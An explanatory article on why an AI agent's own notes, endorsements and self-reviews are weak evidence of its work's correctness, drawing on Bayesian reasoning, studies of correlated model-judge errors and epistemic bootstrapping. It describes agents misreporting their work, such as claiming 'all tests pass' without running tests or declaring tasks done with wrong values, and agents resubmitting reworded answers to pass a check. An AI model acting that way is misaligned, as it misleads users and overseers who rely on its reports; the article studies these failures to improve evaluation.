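# Self-validation in AI agents: why an output should not count as evidence for itself

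## What it means for an agent's output to vouch for itself

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls tools, such as a command line or a web search, reads their results, and continues until it declares its task finished. Some of the text it writes along the way is the product the user asked for, and some is commentary on that product, such as plans, notes, test results, progress reports, and judgments of the work's quality. Self-validation occurs when the user, a developer, a monitoring program, or the agent itself a few steps later treats this commentary as evidence that the product is correct.

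A person who doubts a witness learns little by asking whether the witness is honest. This circularity is harder to spot with agents, because an agent's words pass through files, tools and other models, and can come back looking like something it discovered.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A surrounding program, which engineers call a harness, turns it into an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. If the model replies with a request to run a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole text back. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times. It stops when the model requests no more tools and writes a message to the user. Bolin's example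 of such a message is "I added the architecture.md you asked for", which would end the loop whether or not the file exists.

Only this text carries over from one model call to the next. Each new prompt contains the old one verbatim, followed by the latest items, so the model's input includes its own earlier messages and tool calls (until the conversation grows too long and the harness replaces it with a condensed version). This running record is the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, and separates it from the outcome, the final state of the environment. In its example, a booking agent's transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation.

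Every message in a Codex prompt has a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority. The role indicates how much weight the model should give the content, but it doesn't reliably show who wrote it. For example, Codex inserts a message under the user role that gives the current directory and shell type, though no user typed it. Whether an output is being used to validate itself depends on who wrote the content, not on its role.

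| Part of the transcript | Who composed it |
|---|---|
| System and developer instructions | The model's provider, the harness's developers, sometimes the user |
| The request | The user |
| Description of the working environment | The harness |
| Reasoning, messages and tool calls | The agent |
| Result of running a command, such as a test suite's pass and fail counts | The program that ran |
| Result of opening a file | Whoever wrote the file, possibly the agent |
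| Result of a tool that consults a language model | Another model |

From here on, an observation means a record of the state of the world that neither the agent nor another model composed, such as a database reading or a program's exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure). Test counts, file contents and another model's opinion all reach the agent as tool results, but they are not all observations. Test counts normally are, file contents are only if no model wrote them, and another model's opinion is not. A command's output may not be an observation either, since the agent can have the computer print "all tests pass" and then read those words back as output.

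### A sentence that comes back

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop charge tax twice on discounted orders. The agent finds the faulty line, changes it and writes "all tests pass" in a notes file. The next day, the user opens a new session and asks whether the fix is ready to ship. The agent reads the note and answers that it is, because the project notes record that all tests pass.

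Each step follows common practice. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* describes how its model Claude keeps notes. The model requests a file operation, the developer's application carries it out, and the contents come back to the model as a tool result. When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to record progress there. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, distinguishes a file of instructions that the user writes from "auto memory" that Claude writes. It loads both at the start of every conversation, with a size limit on Claude's own notes, and the model treats both as context.

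The note in the example could have come about in several ways. The agent may have run the full test suite after its last edit and seen every test pass. It may have seen every test pass, then tidied one more function without rerunning the suite. Or it may never have run the suite, and written the sentence because bug fixes so often end with one like it. The notes file is identical in each case, so a reader on the second day cannot tell from it which one happened.

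In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* introduced a feature that clears old tool results when a conversation nears its size limit. For coding work, the announcement describes clearing old file reads and test results while memory preserves debugging insights and architectural decisions. Anthropic reports that clearing combined with memory raised performance by 39 percent over the baseline on an internal set of search tasks. But clearing can also delete a test result and keep the agent's statement about it, so the test output is no longer there to check the statement against.

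For software projects that run over several sessions, Anthropic's documentation advises marking a feature complete only after end-to-end verification confirms that it works, not when the code is written. If an agent follows this advice, its notes about completed features are based on observations. But someone who reads only the notes cannot tell whether the agent followed it.

### Four kinds of statement about oneself

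Agents write many statements about themselves and their output, most of them harmless. These statements differ in how a reader would have to check them.

Readers can check some of an agent's statements about its own output without trusting the agent. Anyone can check "This answer has three steps" by counting them. But that statement establishes very little, since all three steps may be wrong.

When an agent reports an action, such as "I ran the tests", a reader with the full transcript can check the report in seconds by looking for the tool call and its result. Without the transcript, the reader has to take the agent's word for it.

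An evaluator cannot check an agent's report of its internal state, such as "I am fairly sure", against a log entry. The evaluator can instead collect many such reports and see how often the agent was right. If it was right nine times in ten when it used that phrase, readers can take the phrase to mean about a 90% chance of being right. This requires outside knowledge of which answers were right.

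A self-endorsement is an agent's statement that its own output is true, correct, safe or complete, such as "this answer is correct", "the patch is safe" or "the task is complete". Whether the output has that quality is what's in doubt, so a reader can verify the endorsement only by checking the output, and after that no longer needs the endorsement.

Endorsements therefore raise the problem of self-validation directly. Reports of actions and internal states raise it when a reader accepts them in place of the record or track record that would support them. Statements that can be checked on their face do not raise it. The sentence in the running example, "All tests pass", is hard to classify, which is part of why it persists. It has the form of a report on a test run, but on the second day the agent uses it as an endorsement, citing it to show that the fix is good.

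### The non-circularity principle

This use breaks the rule that a statement does not support a claim if the statement rests only on that claim or on the process that produced the claim.

A claim here is any statement in the agent's output that can be true or false. A statement rests on a claim when the claim is the reason for making it, as the second-day answer rests on the saved note. A statement rests on the process that produced the claim when the same model adds it using the same inputs. For example, an agent that writes a patch and then adds "this patch is correct", without running or looking up anything in between, is using only what it already had when it wrote the patch.

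The word "only" is important here. If the agent ran the tests before writing its note, the note also rests on the test runner's output, and the support comes from that output. How much of that support reaches a reader of the note depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the agent writes such a sentence when it is true than when it is false. The principle is narrower. Storing the sentence in a file overnight and reading it back as a tool result adds nothing to whatever value it had as evidence when it was written.

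The principle does not imply that a self-endorsed claim is false or even doubtful. If the agent ran the whole test suite after its last edit and the fix passed, its note saying so is accurate, even if the note is later cited as evidence for itself. The principle also allows a user to ask an agent to check its work. The user should do that on the second day, because a fresh test run produces an exit code that the agent did not write. If the agent rereads its patch and notices a mistake, the mistake counts as evidence because anyone can inspect it.

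"Non-circularity principle" is a descriptive label, not the name of an established doctrine. Logicians have long called the general fault begging the question. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes a closely related fault in agents. "Semantic laundering" occurs when a weakly supported proposition passes through an interface that the system trusts, such as a tool call, and gains a higher standing without any relevant inference. Under the paper's definition, a step adds support only if it introduces new observations or new rules of inference whose correctness has been established externally. Rerunning the tests supplies new observations, but rereading the notes file introduces neither.

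Romanchuk and Bondar also treat one model's review of another's work as circular, because agent and reviewer both produce propositions of the same type, and they hold that a better reviewer would not help. This does not follow from the rule stated above. Two statements can be of the same type without either resting on the other, just as two witnesses can testify without one repeating the other. Whether two particular models are that independent is an empirical question. The paper is a conceptual argument from stated assumptions and contains no measurements that would answer it.

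### Circular support and contradiction

A circle of support need not contain a contradiction. A standard example is the truth-teller, the sentence "this sentence is true". We can consistently assume that it is true, in which case things are as it describes, or that it is false, in which case they are not. The better-known liar, "this sentence is false", leads to a contradiction on either assumption. Kripke's *Outline of a theory of truth* (1975) defines this difference exactly in a formal theory. Roughly, a sentence is grounded if one can settle its truth value by following its references down to sentences that are not about truth. The sentence "'snow is white' is true" is grounded because its truth value depends on whether snow is white. The truth-teller refers only to itself, so it is ungrounded, though not paradoxical.

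An endorsement passes a consistency check in much the same way. The statement "this answer is correct," written under an answer, is true if the answer is right and false if it is wrong, so the two never conflict. A reviewer who searches the running example for contradictions will likewise find none, because the first day's message, the note and the second day's answer all agree.

Unlike the truth-teller ("This sentence is true"), which no fact can settle, the agent's claim that all tests pass can be settled by running the tests. Only the support the agent offers for the claim is circular.

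In an experiment reported in *Phantom Paradoxes* (Bae, 2026), four open language models had trouble telling circularity from contradiction. The experiment used small puzzles in which statements refer to one another's truth. In one of Bae's examples, recast here with people, Ann claims that Bob's statement is true, Bob claims that Carol's is false, and Carol claims that Ann's is false and Bob's is true. Ann and Bob must be right together or wrong together. If both were wrong, Carol would be wrong too, which would make Bob right. The only solution is therefore that Ann and Bob are right and Carol is wrong.

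The main comparison used 56 circular puzzles, each with exactly one solution. Bae paired each puzzle with a twin that had the same solution and almost the same wording, but replaced the references that closed the circle with the constants TRUE and FALSE. The models wrongly labeled the circular puzzles inconsistent 31.0 percentage points more often than the twins (95 percent confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2).

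Difficulty alone does not explain the result. Bae also restated the same conditions as logical constraints that do not mention truth. The models solved only 18 percent of these, compared with 32 percent of the circular puzzles, but called them inconsistent 36.4 percentage points less often.

The effect was 57.1 points for Gemma-2-9B, 43.8 for Llama-3.3-70B, and 11.6 for both Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen3-VL-8B, though the interval for Llama-3.2-11B includes zero. None of the four is near the frontier of 2026, and Bae cautions that closed or reasoning-specialised models may behave differently. In a smaller set of everyday sentences, Qwen3-VL-8B correctly labelled every liar sentence inconsistent and every truth-teller sentence underdetermined.

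These models reported a contradiction that did not exist. An agent that cites its own notes makes a different mistake, treating the notes as support when they provide none, and Bae's puzzles do not test for it. A model that readily reports paradoxes might still approve the tax-bug transcript, because the transcript contains no paradox.

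## How much support a statement can give itself

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate what an endorsement is worth. Suppose a reader has an agent's answer, followed by the agent's sentence "this answer is correct". Before reading that sentence, the reader gives the answer some probability of being right. Afterwards the probability should be

P(right | endorsed) = P(endorsed | right) × P(right) / P(endorsed)

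where the vertical bar means "given that". The same equation holds with "wrong" in place of "right". Dividing one by the other cancels P(endorsed) and leaves

P(right | endorsed) / P(wrong | endorsed) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(endorsed | right) / P(endorsed | wrong)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the first bracket is the prior odds, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio.

An agent that ends every answer with "this is correct" says so whether the answer is right or wrong. The statement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds that the answer is right. Even if the agent is usually right, the high prior its answers deserve comes from its track record and would be the same without the statement.

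Suppose an agent endorses 90 percent of its right answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. The ratio of these rates is 3, so an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right rises to 75 percent if the agent endorses it. The agent withholds endorsement from 10 percent of its right answers and 70 percent of its wrong ones, so the chance falls to 12.5 percent if it doesn't endorse the answer. It endorses 60 percent of all its answers, so the average over both outcomes (0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 12.5) is 50 percent, the same as the starting chance. An endorsement can therefore raise the reader's estimate only if its absence would have lowered it.

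However, an admission of failure is evidence of failure only if the agent makes it more often when it has actually failed. An agent that attaches "this may be wrong" to every fifth answer, whatever its quality, still has a ratio of 1. The two rates can't be estimated from a single transcript; that requires a collection of answers that someone has graded by other means.

### Working for the endorsement

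The rates also change if the agent sees the verdict and reacts to it. Suppose the invented agent may reword a rejected answer and resubmit it without changing its substance, and that each wording of a wrong answer has a fresh 30 percent chance of passing. Within three tries, 66 percent of wrong answers pass, along with nearly all the right ones. The ratio drops from 3 to about 1.5, and an answer that passes has a 60 percent chance of being right. With ten tries, that chance falls to 51 percent.

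The result would be different if the agent threw away each rejected answer and solved the problem again from scratch, with the same 50 percent chance of success. Then 75 percent of the answers that passed would be right, because the check would reject more wrong answers than right ones. But the user would see only answers that had passed, so the pass could not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

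Training against a check has the same two possible effects. A developer who rewards a model for passing can get more right answers, which raises the prior, or wrong answers that pass more easily, which lowers the ratio. When the check is the model's own verdict, the easiest way to earn the reward is to approve everything. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, shows that the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the share of wrong answers the check passes, because a check can pass at most all of the right answers. If it passes 65 percent of wrong answers, the ratio is at most 1.54. If it passes 99 percent, the ratio is at most 1.01, so a pass is close to worthless as evidence.

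### When a second check helps

A user who doubts one check may ask for another. What the second adds depends on whether the two checks tend to fail on the same answers. Go back to the invented check that passes 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, with a prior of 50 percent, and add a second check with the same rates. If each check passes a given kind of answer with probability p, and the correlation between their results on that kind of answer is ρ, then

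P(both pass) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the joint probability for independent checks, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. The formula has to be applied twice, once to right answers (p = 0.9) and once to wrong ones (p = 0.3).

| Checks passed (invented example) | Share of right answers | Share of wrong answers | Likelihood ratio | Chance the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
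| One | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
| Two, independent | 81% | 9% | 9 | 90% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 85.5% | 19.5% | 4.4 | 81% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |

The table uses the same correlation for right and wrong answers, but the correlation on wrong answers matters more. Suppose the checks are independent on right answers and always pass the same wrong ones. After two passes, the odds that the answer is right are 81 to 30, or 73 percent, slightly less than after one pass. This is because a wrong answer that passes the first check always passes the second, while a right answer still has a 10 percent chance of failing it.

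Brilliant's main result concerns a model that criticises its own answer k times. Let G be the answer, T whether it is right, A₁ to Aₖ the verdicts, and Z a blind spot, meaning a kind of problem on which the model both errs and overlooks its errors. The result is

I(T; A₁…Aₖ | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the verdicts together can't reveal more about correctness than the blind spot itself would. The proof rests on an assumption that, once G and Z are known, the verdicts carry no further information about T. It follows that the verdicts and Z together carry only what Z carries, and the verdicts alone can't carry more than that.

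The bound depends mostly on the assumption. Brilliant concedes that one can always choose a Z after the fact that satisfies it, so the bound is informative only if someone lists the kinds of failure in advance. He also doesn't show that the ceiling is low for any real model, and he reports no experiments. A second critique can still help if single verdicts are noisy, because repeating them averages out the noise and moves the reader closer to the ceiling, with less to gain each time. The bound doesn't cover a check that runs the code or verifies a proof, because such a check can show whether the answer is right without being limited by the model's blind spots.

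### How often models make the same mistakes

The evidence so far suggests that different models share many blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On the larger one, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

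This overlap inflates grades. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others, the less accurate models scored higher than they should have, because the key contained some of the same mistakes. This can happen even when a judge doesn't favour its own text.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options would seem plausible to anyone. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the behaviour of the other 36 models to estimate how much agreement to expect on a given question. They also measured how similar two models' writing was by how much space a compression program could save by compressing their texts together. On a scale where 0 is the expected agreement and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the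 most similar writing averaged 0.167 and those with the least similar averaged 0.086. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. For someone who wants a second opinion, however, this correction removes too much, because a misconception shared by all 38 models counts as expected agreement even though asking a second model won't expose it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* reports a 2026 benchmark in which the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, including many that the vote got wrong.

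Answering questions is not quite the same as checking someone else's answers, so studies of model judges, which are language models that grade outputs, are closer to the point. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To express how much independent information n judges provide when their errors have an average correlation of ρ, he used a standard formula from survey statistics:

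effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges at that correlation could never raise this above 2.6. The judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9 percent of those. Unanimous independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 human annotators, and he deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

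Kohli's panel included older models such as GPT-4o. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Two copies of a small Qwen model that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, so using models from three companies did not guarantee more independence than training the same small model twice.

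Weaker models tend to fail on different items than frontier models do. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between a frontier judge and a small open one. Adding five small judges to six frontier judges doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. Yet the three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3 percent without the small judges. More independent votes help, but they don't make up for a low likelihood ratio on each vote.

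These figures can't be used directly in the invented example, because they pool all the items and the example needs separate correlations for right and wrong answers. But the measured correlations are well below 1, so a second judge usually adds something, though much less than a count of votes would imply. This counts against Romanchuk and Bondar's view that one model's review of another is circular, at least in practice, because a circular review would add nothing and the correlations would be close to 1.

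The highest figure comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The human range comes from earlier, separate research, which makes the gap between people and models less certain. Some of the models' correlation would also arise with any forecasters, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction.

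### The driver who checks her gauge by reading it

All these studies needed an answer key, because agreement between two models looks the same whether both are right or both are wrong. Philosophers have examined an extreme version of this problem, in which one source provides both the reading and the check on it.

Jonathan Vogel introduced the example in 2000, and Titelbaum lays out its steps in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne has no idea whether her car's fuel gauge works. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she deduces that the gauge was right this time. She does the same every day, collects a perfect record of agreement, and infers that the gauge is reliable. This reasoning is called bootstrapping. The record would be just as perfect if the needle were stuck, because Roxanne uses the gauge to determine how full the tank is. The record's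 likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it is for the agent that always says "correct".

Vogel meant the example as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge does work, so reliabilism seems to imply that each of her steps, and therefore her conclusion, is justified. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before one has reason to think the source is reliable.

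Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning breaks down. Titelbaum objects that Roxanne is conducting what he calls a no-lose investigation. She starts without justification for believing that the gauge works. She knows in advance that nothing she sees will count against it and that, on the theory in question, she will end up justified if it does work. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man and orders him to tell stories of his conquests, inventing convincing ones if he has no true ones. The stories can't settle the matter even if they are true. The averaging in the Bayesian example shows the same thing, since a verdict could raise the estimate only if it could also have lowered it.

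Barnett (2013) argues in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* that the mistake comes earlier. Roxanne was never entitled to believe that the tank was full, because she had no reason to trust the gauge. On this view, using a doubtful source to check itself is no special error, because one should not rely on it for other matters either. The difficulty is explaining where the first reason to trust any source could come from, and James Van Cleve has argued that a theory strict enough to rule out bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

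Others let Roxanne believe that the tank is full but deny that this belief can support the conclusion that the gauge was right. Similarly, someone who sees a red wall can't use its colour to rule out a white wall under red light, since the two would look the same. Barnett objects that if Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full, and can see that the gauge must then have been right, she can hardly remain undecided about whether it was. Weisberg instead rejects the whole type of reasoning that bootstrapping uses. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, reply that this is too sweeping and that modest restrictions are enough to block Roxanne's conclusion.

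For someone evaluating an agent, the choice between these diagnoses makes little practical difference. On each of them, Roxanne needs a dipstick.

### A model that agrees with itself

Barnett's second example is closer to a self-endorsement. Raymond is on an island where knights answer every question correctly, knaves answer every question incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" Knights and knaves both say yes, and fools say yes half the time. If the three types were equally likely beforehand, a "yes" raises the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33 to 40 percent, because it rules out some of the fools but none of the knaves. Barnett concludes that the answer can't justify Raymond in believing he has met a knight, and 40 percent is certainly too low to justify that belief.

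Asking a language model the same question many times serves a similar purpose. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so repeated runs (samples) can give different answers. If 19 of 20 samples agree, the model is not behaving like a fool on that question, but it may still be behaving like a knave, because a model with a settled misconception will repeat it. Brilliant therefore classes agreement across samples as a correlated check, not an external one.

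This agreement can still be evidence about an answer, because the samples might have disagreed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives the same answer in at least nine of ten samples on 80 percent of the questions it gets right and 40 percent of those it gets wrong. Agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises a 50 percent chance that the answer is right to 67 percent. Taking a hundred samples instead of ten measures more precisely how often the model gives each answer, but does little to help on questions where its most common answer is wrong.

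The two percentages in that example have to come from questions with known answers. If a developer instead uses the model's most common answer as the answer key and finds that 95 percent of its samples match, that figure measures how consistent the model is. Calling it the model's accuracy would repeat Roxanne's mistake.

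## How an agent's own words come back to it as evidence

Roxanne can at least see that both of her beliefs come from the same gauge, but an agent often can't tell that a piece of evidence began as its own guess. The guess can come back as a settled point in the transcript, a saved note, a tool's result or another agent's approval, and each of these forms loses some of the information about how the text was produced.

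### The agent's earlier messages

Suppose the agent in the tax example searches one folder and writes, "The checkout module is the only code that calculates tax." The sentence stays in the transcript with an assistant label, which shows who wrote it but doesn't show that the agent had searched only one folder. Ten steps later, the agent treats its guess as fact and plans its fix around it.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that commit early to an assumption and then treat intermediate outputs as validation instead of as a reason to check it again. For example, an agent fixing a bug that charges tax twice might assume the bug is in the checkout module. If it edits that module and the checkout tests pass, it may conclude that it looked in the right place. But those tests would also pass if the invoice code were still charging tax twice.

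*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of the problem. It tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on questions they often got wrong, and the models defended their wrong answers with further false claims. Yet in separate checks, ChatGPT identified 67 percent of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87 percent. The paper calls this "hallucination snowballing", meaning that a model commits to an early mistake and then makes others that it would otherwise have avoided.

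Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by rewriting models' histories. They gave each model a dictionary that paired words with numbers and asked it to keep a running total as new words arrived. They then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. A model that correctly added the next number to a wrong total still got credit for that turn, so an inherited wrong total could not by itself lower the score. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, even in very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, that were almost perfect when the history contained no errors.

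Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. This suggests that a model can avoid the problem by working from the original inputs, though a long sum is much easier to redo than a day of software work.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) finds that errors cluster more in larger models. Chakrabarti had models write long factual answers, used Claude to check each claim on the web, and compared how often an unsupported claim followed another unsupported claim with how often one followed a supported claim. Among Qwen3 models, the ratio of these two rates rose from 1.08 to 1.71 as size increased, while the rate after a supported claim fell from 74 to 29 percent. Larger models therefore make fewer new errors, but each error raises the risk of another by more.

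Differences in topic difficulty could explain part of this clustering. The ratio stayed above 1 when Chakrabarti used only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. He also used a stronger model to steer word choice after an unsupported claim, which prevented 21 to 60 percent of the unsupported claims that would have followed. The models answered from memory with their reasoning mode switched off, so the figures may not apply to agents that reason and use tools.

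His results also bear on checking an answer by sampling it repeatedly. Semantic entropy, a common warning signal, measures how much the meaning varies across samples. It was 28 to 34 percent lower for unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim than for the first in a run, so the signal gives a weaker warning once the model has made an error.

In studies like these, a model may be continuing a pattern of errors without treating its earlier text as a reason for anything. Records of real tasks show more directly what agents do with a mistaken belief. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to message two colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson, but its click command was malformed. The agent assumed that the click had worked, although the screen it observed still showed Mike's chat, and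 sent Mark's password to Mike.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 74 of them, agents kept and reused a wrong plan, fact or belief. In 68, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 cases, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19.

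Claude annotated the sample in this study, and no one has yet checked how well its labels agree with human labels. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents notice such evidence and recover.

A model may fail to challenge its own text partly because of how that text is labelled. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's recorded reasoning and asked the model to audit it. In other trials they added an exact copy of the claim, labelled as a user message, a tool result or a memory entry. For three of the models, the table shows how often each explicitly rejected an arithmetic error, as a share of 30 trials per condition.

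| Model | Error only in the model's own reasoning | Copy in a user message | Copy in a tool result | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |

Some of the increase comes from repeating the claim and setting it apart, which would draw attention to it under any label. When Chen and colleagues separated these effects in one model, the role label added to the effect of the boundary around the copy. Models that didn't explicitly reject the error hadn't necessarily accepted it, since they often reached the right final answer without mentioning it. But an error that isn't rejected stays in an agent's transcript, where later steps can use it.

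The simplest remedy is to remove the agent's earlier messages. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code to plot data with one method, UMAP, and later with another, t-SNE. The model wrote correct t-SNE code when its earlier reply was removed, but when that reply was in the context, it carried over a UMAP setting and introduced a bug. Across four models and a large set of real conversations, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often preserved the quality of the next reply.

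Deleting the model's earlier replies causes problems when a request depends on them, as "now shorten the second paragraph" does. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that deletion helps less as requests depend more on those replies. It proposes having a model check the conversation for errors before each reply and, if it finds any, discard the assistant's messages and rebuild the task from what the user wrote. But a checking model that can see the assistant's earlier reasoning tends to adopt it, so the check can make the same error.

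### Notes saved for another session

Suppose the agent saves its guess in its notes at the end of the first day: "Checkout is the only code that calculates tax." The next morning, the user asks it to fix the tax on invoices. The agent reads the note, concludes that the invoice code has no tax calculation to fix, and looks for the fault in checkout again.

On the first day, when the sentence was still part of the transcript, a careful reader could scroll up and see that the agent had searched only one folder. The note doesn't include the search, or any "probably" that the agent left out when it summarised.

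Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns in *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* that a made-up fact stored in one session becomes context for the next, where the agent can build an answer consistent with the false premise. AWS recommends checking outputs against a reference text before saving them, and having a second model compare important ones with the original context. These checks can stop the guess on the first day if the reference contains only the code and the search results. On the second day, the context also includes the note containing the guess, so if the check uses that context as its reference, a repetition of the guess will pass.

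In AWS's AgentCore Memory, a language model compares new information with similar stored entries, then adds it, updates an existing entry or skips it. An old guess can therefore influence how the system records a new finding. The system marks outdated entries as invalid instead of deleting them, which lets an engineer trace an error later. AWS's guidance doesn't include figures on how often any of this happens.

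The results from Chen and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, since a memory label usually made models more willing to reject an error. They also found that, by default, models adopted a wrong claim from an outside source at most 3.3 percent of the time, but a single instruction to trust the claim without verifying it removed this resistance.

Chen and colleagues used arithmetic and logic puzzles, which a model can solve again from the prompt. But an agent can't tell by reasoning alone whether other code in the project calculates tax. It has to search the code again, which takes time, and saving that time is often the reason for keeping notes.

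### Opinions and receipts from tools

An agent can also ask another model for an opinion through a tool. Romanchuk and Bondar illustrate this with sample code in which an agent running on GPT-5-mini has a tool called "risk_expert", described as "Assesses task risk". When the agent uses it, the tool sends the task to GPT-5.2, and the harness adds the reply to the transcript as a tool result, just as it would add a database reading.

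The agent isn't told that a model wrote the tool's reply. If it asks whether a change to the payment system is dangerous and the tool returns "High risk", the agent sees only the tool's name and the answer. It can't tell whether the answer came from incident records or from a common opinion about payment systems. If the agent included its own guess in the question, the answer may partly restate that guess.

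A tool that runs ordinary code can mislead in a different way. Wang and colleagues describe agents that passed placeholder text, such as the file path "path_to_local_copy", to a tool that then reported success. That result shows that the tool accepted the input, but not that the file existed.

Success messages cause trouble even when they are accurate. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, studied agents that had to find the right value for each square of a grid and save it. In 1,074 of 1,350 runs, the agent declared the task done. In 393 of those, at least one value was wrong even though a receipt had confirmed that it was saved. The receipt was an observation that the save went through, but it gave no evidence that the agent had chosen the right value.

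Pakhomov and colleagues also tested what happens when the message reporting an action's result is wrong. They paused agents after a database write, added either a success or a failure message to the transcript, and separately controlled whether the write had taken effect. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then took over. When the write was missing, the models completed 45 percent of tasks after a failure message and 28 percent after a success message. When the write was present, they completed 38 percent and 49 percent, respectively. The models often relied on the message, but the two messages also differed in content. The failure message included a statement that no data had changed, while the success message was whatever confirmation the application normally returned.

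Editing an error out of an agent's history can make its later work worse. In the grid task, Pakhomov and colleagues added a note that identified a wrong value and gave the correct one. Agents then got 66 percent of later targets right, compared with 51 percent when the note was empty. When they instead edited the history to show that the agent had already saved the correct value, the share fell from 50 to 44 percent. Agents could see the correct value in both cases, but the edited history hid the fact that the grid still needed fixing.

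### Approval from a second agent

A second agent may receive the first agent's conclusion, its reasoning or both. In another of Romanchuk and Bondar's code samples, an "analyst" agent concludes that "Task X should be prioritized" and a "validator" replies that the analysis is correct. The program adds this reply to the claim's evidence and marks the claim as "validated".

The status "validated" doesn't show what the validator examined. The validator may have found new support in the project's files, or it may have only reread the analyst's paragraph and found it sensible. A third agent that sees only the status can't tell which happened.

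*From Spark to Fire* (2026), which models how errors spread among agents, distinguishes between repeating a claim and relying on it. An agent adopts an error only when it uses the error as a premise or commits to it. If enough agents adopt the error and it becomes locked in, they reach a false consensus. The number of agents that agree would then mostly reflect how far the original claim had spread.

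Later agents may strengthen an early false claim, but *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) notes that they may also soften, correct or replace it. A second agent can therefore stop the first agent's false claim from returning to it as evidence, depending on what the second agent checks.

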